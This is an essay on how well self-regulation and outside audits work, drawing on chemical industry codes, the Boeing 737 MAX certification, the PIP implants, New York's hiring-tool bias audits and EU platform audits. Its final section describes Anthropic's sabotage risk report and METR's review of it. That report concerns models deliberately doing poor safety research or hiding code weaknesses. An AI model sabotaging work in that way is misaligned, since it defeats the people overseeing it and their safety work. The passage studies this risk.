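The American chemical industry's poor reputation in the 1980s became much worse after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for cutting pollution. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report, signed by the chief executive, that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

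King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they weighted each chemical by its "reportable quantity", the size of spill that a company must report as an emergency:

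weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were larger, or were better known. Unlike TRUSTe's membership, the program's didn't get worse over time, since firms that joined later resembled existing members. The presence of dirtier firms doesn't by itself prove bad faith. They may have wanted to look cleaner than they were, but they also had the most to learn from other members.

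Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. This stricter test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect in either direction. King and Lenox's cautious conclusion that members improved no faster than others seems right.

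The study also relies on emissions figures that companies report themselves. If members reported more carefully than non-members, they would look dirtier by comparison than they were. The study also leaves out accidents and worker safety, which the codes covered.

In 2002 the industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes tend to have an outside threat to discipline members and an impartial check on compliance.

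### Plants that reported their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations and promise to keep policing their operations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined whether such disclosures are a reliable sign of good behaviour. Plants that disclosed violations and made the promise went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these plants, and the results suggest that this leniency was justified.

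The plants chose to come forward, so they may have improved because of the kind of company that does so, not because of the promise. This may not matter much to a regulator deciding whom to inspect, since the promise can help predict which plants will improve even if it doesn't cause the improvement. It matters more to a government that wants to make such reports compulsory, because companies forced to report may not behave like those that volunteered.

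In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Toffel and Short found fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution at self-policing plants with clean past records, but found no evidence of this at plants with worse records. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that watching companies works better than warning them. Most violations disclosed under the policy have been minor, such as faulty record-keeping, so a company could perhaps admit to small faults to distract from large ones.

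### Why the results differ

The chemical industry's programme and the EPA's policy differ in at least three ways. Companies in Responsible Care, the industry's programme, claimed to act responsibly. The trade association never expelled any of them, and its reports didn't need outside verification. Plants that disclosed to the EPA were admitting violations to a regulator that sent inspectors and could punish violators. The two studies also measured different outcomes at different plants, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

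An admission is easier to believe because few companies would invent a violation. It is also evidence that the company checks for violations, since a plant that never looks for them has none to report. Signing a code of conduct requires no such checks, so careless companies can do it as easily as careful ones. If a vendor told a regulator that its last update had made its hiring tool reject more women, the regulator would learn that the vendor tests its updates, which a statement of commitment to fairness wouldn't show.

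A company gains from admitting a violation in exchange for a lower penalty only if it might otherwise pay the full one. Responsible Care's members were subject to the same environmental laws as other companies, so the existence of a regulator wasn't enough to make the programme work. Members reported to a trade association, which had little power over them, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

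Experience in nuclear power suggests that companies' claims about their own conduct can also be reliable if somebody checks them. King and Lenox describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses its members' plants. It has twice given its own assessment to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had advantages that most industries lack, including few members and little competition between them. Still, both the institute and BBBOnLine verified companies' claims, and both had better results than TRUSTe, the app stores or Responsible Care.

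Checking therefore seems to matter more than whether a company claims a virtue or admits a fault. Inspectors were always present under the EPA's policy, so it can't show how reliable admissions would be without them. AI developers' voluntary commitments are mostly claims of virtue, and a later section examines how well they have held up. The 2008 results support leniency only towards plants with clean records. A regulator that wanted to reward AI companies for admitting faults would have trouble applying that condition, because most of them have no long history of inspections.

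## What official investigations of failed certification found

Studies that compare many firms can show that a certificate was unreliable, but they rarely show how the certifier missed something. Official investigators can, because they have the power to demand emails and question staff. Congressional staff received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

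Such investigations can't show how often certification fails, since nobody investigates a certificate that caused no trouble. Under the American system that approved the 737 MAX, only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States in more than ten years. Investigators also know that the project they are examining ended badly, and they might find the same faults in projects that ended well. For example, if a regulator was understaffed when it approved an unsafe aircraft but just as understaffed when it approved safe ones, the case that understaffing caused the disaster is weaker.

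### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how it handled. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017.

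The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in some way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concludes that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

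Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. That office covered five families of aircraft. The FAA initially let Boeing's representatives accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated that review too.

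The House committee's findings show what Boeing's staff knew and the FAA did not:

1. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Four authorised representatives knew of this evidence. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
2. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
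3. In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not tell the FAA.
4. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

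The 10-second result mattered because Boeing's safety case assumed that a pilot would react within 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second. In 4 seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome, but in 10 seconds it would move 2.7 degrees. The 4-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the fault. The FAA could therefore have questioned the assumption without seeing Boeing's simulator result.

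Information also failed to pass between groups inside the FAA. One group decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had designed MCAS for sharp, high-speed turns that a normal passenger flight would never make. It later redesigned the system to activate across nearly the whole speed range, including around take-off and landing. In the statement of facts published by the Department of Justice (2021), Boeing admitted that it had told the airworthiness group about this expansion but not the training group.

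The training group had meanwhile provisionally approved a short computer course for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Boeing badly wanted this result because simulator training would have cost its customers much more. In November 2016, its chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two then deliberately concealed the change from the training group. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud, so Boeing's admission shouldn't be read as a finding against him.

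Even the airworthiness staff may not have understood what Boeing had told them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS, and had scattered its description of the system across several documents. An important hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that left out key assumptions. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This can't be verified, but they had identified specific problems that an engineer with the full description could have spotted, such as MCAS's novel use of the stabiliser.

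Boeing's representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Moving the work back to the FAA might not have solved this problem. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787.

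### A compliant aircraft

Boeing and the FAA both defended the certification as compliant with the rules. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, concluded that both had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that some failures to pass on information had broken no rules. It saw this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice.

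The international reviewers doubted parts of the compliance defence. They couldn't establish how Boeing had shown compliance with one autopilot rule and questioned whether its stall tests met another rule, so they asked the FAA to look again at both. They also thought an aircraft could meet every rule and still be unsafe, because regulations can't anticipate every interaction in a complex system. Under the rule for modified aircraft, Boeing had to reassess only the parts a change affected, and could certify some of the design under standards from 1967. Nobody had to assess how all the changes worked together with the crew. AI developers that update a model in small steps could leave the same gap if each assessment covers only the latest change.

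The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report, and some of the language is harsh. But the international review, the inspector general and Boeing's own admissions support much of the report's main account of how information was lost.

Boeing avoided trial in 2021 through an agreement with the Justice Department. The department later determined that Boeing had breached it by failing to put an adequate compliance and ethics programme in place. In 2025, the department nevertheless agreed in principle to drop the fraud charge. PBS reported that Boeing would pay or invest over $1.1 billion, including $445 million in extra compensation for the families of those killed.

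### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC required it to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. For the period from 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

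This period overlapped with the misuse of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained information on up to 87 million users. According to the privacy group EPIC (2018), PwC prepared its report after the consultancy had harvested the data. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015.

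PwC's conclusion rested on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". In an assessment of this kind, the company describes its own controls and the assessor examines whether they work as described. Suppose one control requires app developers to accept a policy against selling users' data. An assessor could sample 50 developers, confirm that all 50 had accepted the policy, and correctly report that the control worked. The test wouldn't reveal that one of them had sold the data anyway. (This example is invented, and PwC's actual tests may have been more demanding.)

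PwC's report may therefore have been accurate about the controls Facebook described and still have missed a violation of the settlement. EPIC argues that the data transfer was such a violation, because the settlement barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access outsiders had to users' information. Facebook let users restrict what apps could see, but Senator Catherine Cortez Masto argued at a hearing in April 2018 that burying this option in the settings didn't meet the settlement's requirements for consent.

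Another possible explanation is that Facebook never told PwC what it had learned in 2015, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. EPIC had to file a freedom of information request to get the 2017 assessment and received a redacted copy, so outsiders couldn't fully check the work. According to *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC*, a Reuters report published by Firstpost, PwC declined to comment and Facebook said it remained strongly committed to protecting people. PwC's only defence on record is the wording of its opinion, in which it promised only reasonable assurance "in all material respects".

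There is less evidence about the mechanism here than for the 737 MAX, where investigators published internal messages. But the FTC seems to have seen reliance on management as a weakness. In 2019, it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the 2012 settlement, and the new settlement requires assessors to do their own fact-gathering and testing rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. The same change would help with AI audits in which the developer writes the list of safeguards that the auditor tests.

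### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. European law required PIP to have a "notified body" approve its quality system. Notified bodies are usually private firms that the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the unapproved silicone from the inspectors. Because the visits were announced, staff could clear it away beforehand so that the factory appeared to use the approved material. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

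Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that it could have discovered the fraud from delivery notes and invoices. A hypothetical company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of silicone, would need 30 tonnes of the approved kind. An inspector who found invoices for only 5 tonnes would know that something was wrong, even if the factory looked in order. The company could forge the missing invoices, but the inspector could then compare them with the supplier's records.

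TÜV maintained that the fraud was "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). This is plausible for an inspector who announces each visit and sees only what the company presents. But the French authorities did detect it, helped by surgeons' reports of unusual numbers of ruptured implants. Their success shows that "undetectable" is too strong, but it doesn't prove that TÜV should have caught the fraud in its early years.

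German courts twice rejected Schmitt's claim, finding that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, according to the law firm CMS (2017). Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what a notified body owes to patients. The EU court ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all necessary steps to find out.

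Under this standard, a certifier that looks less carefully finds less evidence and so has fewer duties to investigate. The court did confirm that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*). Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

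French courts were more willing to hold TÜV responsible, though not consistently. In one case, a court ordered it to pay €60 million towards possible compensation for 20,000 women. In another, an appeal court cleared TÜV, but France's highest court overturned that decision in October 2018, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent. More than ten years after the fraud came to light, it was still unclear how much TÜV would have to pay. Such uncertainty weakens deterrence, because a certifier receives its fee now, while any penalty would come years later and could be disputed in court.

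EU rules now require notified bodies to visit manufacturers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years. At that minimum, PIP would have received about two surprise visits in the decade when TÜV made eight announced ones. Two visits may be enough to catch a factory that uses the wrong material every day, but they would be much less likely to catch an AI company that departs from its safety procedures only in the weeks before a release.

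### Accusations against Delve

A more recent case involves Delve, a start-up that sells software to automate compliance work and that Inc. reports was valued at $300 million. Delve helped companies quickly obtain security certificates and reports, including SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking much of this work.

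*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve fabricated evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and used "certification mills" that approved reports without proper checks. Delve disputed this and said its reports resembled one another because they followed standard industry templates. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, describes the claims as unproven. They are therefore weaker evidence than the findings on Boeing.

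Delve's explanation could account for similar wording, but it doesn't address the charge that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. An investigator with access to the files could test that charge by comparing when each conclusion first appeared with when the auditor opened the evidence. Identical test results for companies with different systems would also be suspicious, like the repeated readings from "donor" cars in Mexico City.

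Inc. reports that several of Delve's customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, didn't wait for an investigation before announcing that they were moving to rival platforms. They had reason to hurry, since IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability themselves. Even after switching, a customer would still have to find out which of its past assurances to its own clients were true.

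## What mandatory algorithm audits have produced

PIP and Facebook both had to obtain outside assessments, PIP under European law and Facebook under a settlement, so requiring an assessment doesn't by itself make it reliable. Laws requiring algorithm audits are newer. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to collect the audits and examine their methods.

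### What the New York law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose candidates or promote staff in the city. Every year, an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex and race, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool, but it need not offer them another way to apply unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. Vendors have no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere.

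New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If a supermarket gives a screening tool's score 51% of the weight in its hiring decisions and an interview 49%, it needs an audit. A rival that uses the same software but reverses the weights doesn't. During the public consultation, civil society groups warned that employers would use this test to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

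The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

The earlier screener that passed 20% of men and 13% of women would give women an impact ratio of 0.65. If a tool produces scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference in pass rates. The screener whose scores averaged 50 for both sexes, but varied more among men, would get a ratio of 1.0, because half of each group scores above the median. At the supermarket's cut-off of 70, the ratio would be 0.48.

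Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.65 has complied with the city's law and can keep using the tool, unless another law prohibits it. The idea was that job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then demand better ones. An employer that breaks the law can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, job posting or applicant.

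### Who published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

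The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find. It might also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity null compliance. It leaves the compliance rate unknown. If the law covered only 20 of the employers, 18 reports would mean that 90% complied, but if it covered 200, the rate would be 9%.

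The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Another employer in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. But it seems unlikely that ordinary job seekers would do much better than students with an hour's training and a specific document to look for. Only 31% of the records that the students thought might be audit reports were actually audit reports.

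Wright and colleagues propose that such laws should cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. An investigator would then only have to show that the employer used the tool. This would require audits of some tools that barely influence decisions, but it would remove most of the uncertainty.

### How often the ratios fall below four-fifths

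Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, so about 98% were at or above it (their text gives 96%). In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports published up to November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

| Study | What it counted | Share below 0.8 |
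|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Single ratios | 2% |
| Gerchick and colleagues | Sets of ratios (by sex, by race, or by both) with at least one below 0.8 | 23% |
| Gerchick and colleagues | Whole audits with at least one ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

These figures can all be right, because an audit has many chances to include a low ratio. A complete one has two ratios for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations, or 23 in total. If each had the same chance of being below 0.8 as in the earlier study, independently of the others, the chance of at least one low ratio would be:

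1 − (377/386)²³ ≈ 42%

If 4% of single ratios were low, the result would be 61%. The observed 53% lies between the two. The calculation is rough, since ratios within an audit aren't independent and many audits leave some out. The two studies also used different samples. But it shows that the later figure could have arisen without tools becoming more biased.

The relevant figure depends on who is asking. A Black woman applying for a job wants to know the ratio for Black women, while a regulator deciding whether to investigate a tool wants to know whether any group does badly. For the regulator, the 98% figure is far too reassuring. None of the low ratios in the later study came from comparisons by sex alone, so an auditor who compared only men with women would have missed all of them.

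But a low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is biased. Suppose a tool selects 40% of every group in the long run. In a group of 50 applicants, it would still select 15 or fewer about 10% of the time by chance, which gives a ratio of 0.75 or less. The law makes this problem worse by comparing every group with the group that has the highest selection rate, which may also be high by chance.

Published audits probably also make the tools in use look better than they are. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. Employers have good reason to keep a bad result private, because federal officials or rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination case. The maximum fine for hiding it is $547,500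 a year if the city counts one violation per day, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

### Missing and artificial data

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, data on sex or race was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, it was missing for more than half of them. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants have missing data but lets them leave those applicants out of the ratios.

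To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group could have. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s the number of those that the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to the group, then:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most-selected group has a selection rate of 0.5. The reported impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is exactly the federal threshold. Now suppose there are another 50 applicants whose group is unknown, and all of them belong to this group. If the tool rejected all 50, the group's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27, and its ratio 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio 1.2. The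 reported ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with serious discrimination against the group or with a clear advantage for it.

In 70% of the cases where Gerchick and colleagues could do this calculation, the lower end of the range was below 0.8. This shows that the missing data could change the results, but it isn't an estimate of how many tools discriminate, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

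Auditors could narrow the range by counting how many of the 50 applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which the employer already knows. If it selected 20 of them, the group's lowest possible selection rate is 40/130, which occurs if all 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and none of the 20 selected ones do. The highest is 60/120, which occurs if the reverse is true. With the comparison rate still at 0.5, the ratio is between 0.62 and 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for applicants of unknown group, which would allow calculations like this.

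Auditors are allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of all ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. The exemption has a statistical basis, since a ratio based on six people means little, but it could let a tool reject every Native American applicant year after year without any audit showing it. Pooling several years of data for small groups would be a better solution.

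The law permits artificial "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some of them, the auditor produced the scores with a random-number generator. Random scores have no connection with the tool, and with enough of them every group's ratio will be close to 1. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Even an audit with real data may have little relevance to the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even though those employers may set different cut-offs for different jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same underlying analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

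Some auditors also declared that tools had "passed", although the law has no pass mark. One did so in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That may be because its clients posted only their good results. Basic errors were also common. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because every group is compared with the most-selected one.

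Gerchick and one of her five colleagues work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring tools. The team published its data and code, so others can check the counts. But neither study yields a false-pass rate, because New York has no pass mark and no independent test of the same tools on the same applicants.

### What the auditors say

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work* during the law's first months. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Several complained that the definition of a covered tool was too open to interpretation, and some said clients began by asking whether an audit was worth the money.

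Getting data was one of the hardest parts of auditing. Although the employer has the legal duty, the vendor usually has the data and may refuse to share it, sometimes citing a non-disclosure agreement. One auditor described having to be aggressive with vendors. Other auditors guessed applicants' sex and race from their names, although the city's rules forbid this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

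The rules also barely specify which applicants to include. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee denied doing this, and the study gives no evidence of how often it happens. A regulator would struggle to detect such selection from a published summary, which shows only totals, but could do so much more easily with access to the full hiring records.

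The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but employers choose and pay their auditors. Many interviewees had audited companies with which they already had a relationship, and several also sold their clients advice. Some thought that working closely with a client improved its data and therefore the audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Some early audits were hardly independent in any ordinary sense, because another department of the employer did them.

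Audit workers told the researchers that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. This is the impression of a small group, and people who sell audits gain if the public thinks hiring tools are biased. But these workers have seen results that employers never published, so their view deserves some weight. It is also consistent with the suspicion that the published audits are skewed toward favorable results.

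The law may have done some good inside companies. One auditor said it had led clients to discuss what their tools did and to document them for the first time. Wright and colleagues think this is the most likely way for the law to improve hiring. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether such discussions led to fairer decisions.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. It received only two complaints about automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). Rejected applicants rarely know that a tool assessed them, and even those who do can't easily tell whether the law covers it.

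In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of this record and called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

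The Comptroller's staff also examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's technology experts.

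The 17 violations are only potential ones, and one company may account for several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled. The sample therefore left out employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations might be. This makes the result better evidence about the department's reviews than about employers in general.

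The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to see any, because it had received only two complaints, its helpline misdirected most callers and its reviews missed most of the possible problems. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. But, citing limited resources, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. These refusals matter more than the changes it accepted, because applicants who don't know they have anything to report won't use a better helpline.

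The department has become more assertive since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, the commissioner since early 2026. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In May, a City Council bill proposed a separate office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

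Apparently none of this had led to a publicly reported fine under Local Law 144 by late 2026. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers writing about AI rules for employers, still singled out the Comptroller's review as the notable development under the law. The department may have unannounced investigations under way, but until it penalises someone, an employer with a bad audit has little reason to publish it, because doing so could lead to a lawsuit, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

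### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and avoids some of New York's mistakes. The European Commission designates the companies that must comply, using a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt. The auditor must also reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the overall opinion is positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the report but can remove confidential information.

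The Act keeps the client-pays model, with some limits. Fees can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before or after the audit. But the same firm can audit a platform for up to ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat, so it has a lot of future business to lose. Groves and colleagues mention management consultancies among the firms offering these audits. These consultancies have more staff than the small companies that dominate New York's market, but they also have more services to sell once the 12 months are over.

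Some obligations on recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each user sees, are much easier to audit than others. Large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can test this by creating several accounts with different histories, switching them all to that version and comparing the recommendations. Platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their recommenders, such as harm to children or to elections. There is no agreed measure of how much reduction is enough, so the auditor has to judge, and the laboratory experiments on accountants suggest that a paying client is most likely to influence an auditor's answer when it depends on judgment.

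The Commission can demand information, inspect a platform and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover without waiting for an auditor to find a problem. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over its paid check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier, before the platforms published their first audits, so an audit can't have prompted it.

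## How AI developers' own safety claims have held up

Auditors of large platforms in Europe work from legal duties, whereas frontier AI developers mostly judge their models against policies they wrote themselves. They publish the results in risk reports or in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Checking these claims requires comparing them with evidence that the company didn't publish. The fullest record of such checks concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and saw some internal material each time.

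### Sabotage by the models

The earliest of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run for possible future obligations. It concluded that the company's models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research or hide a weakness in a company's code.

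METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind a previous decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the report's argument depended on, but couldn't publish the answers.

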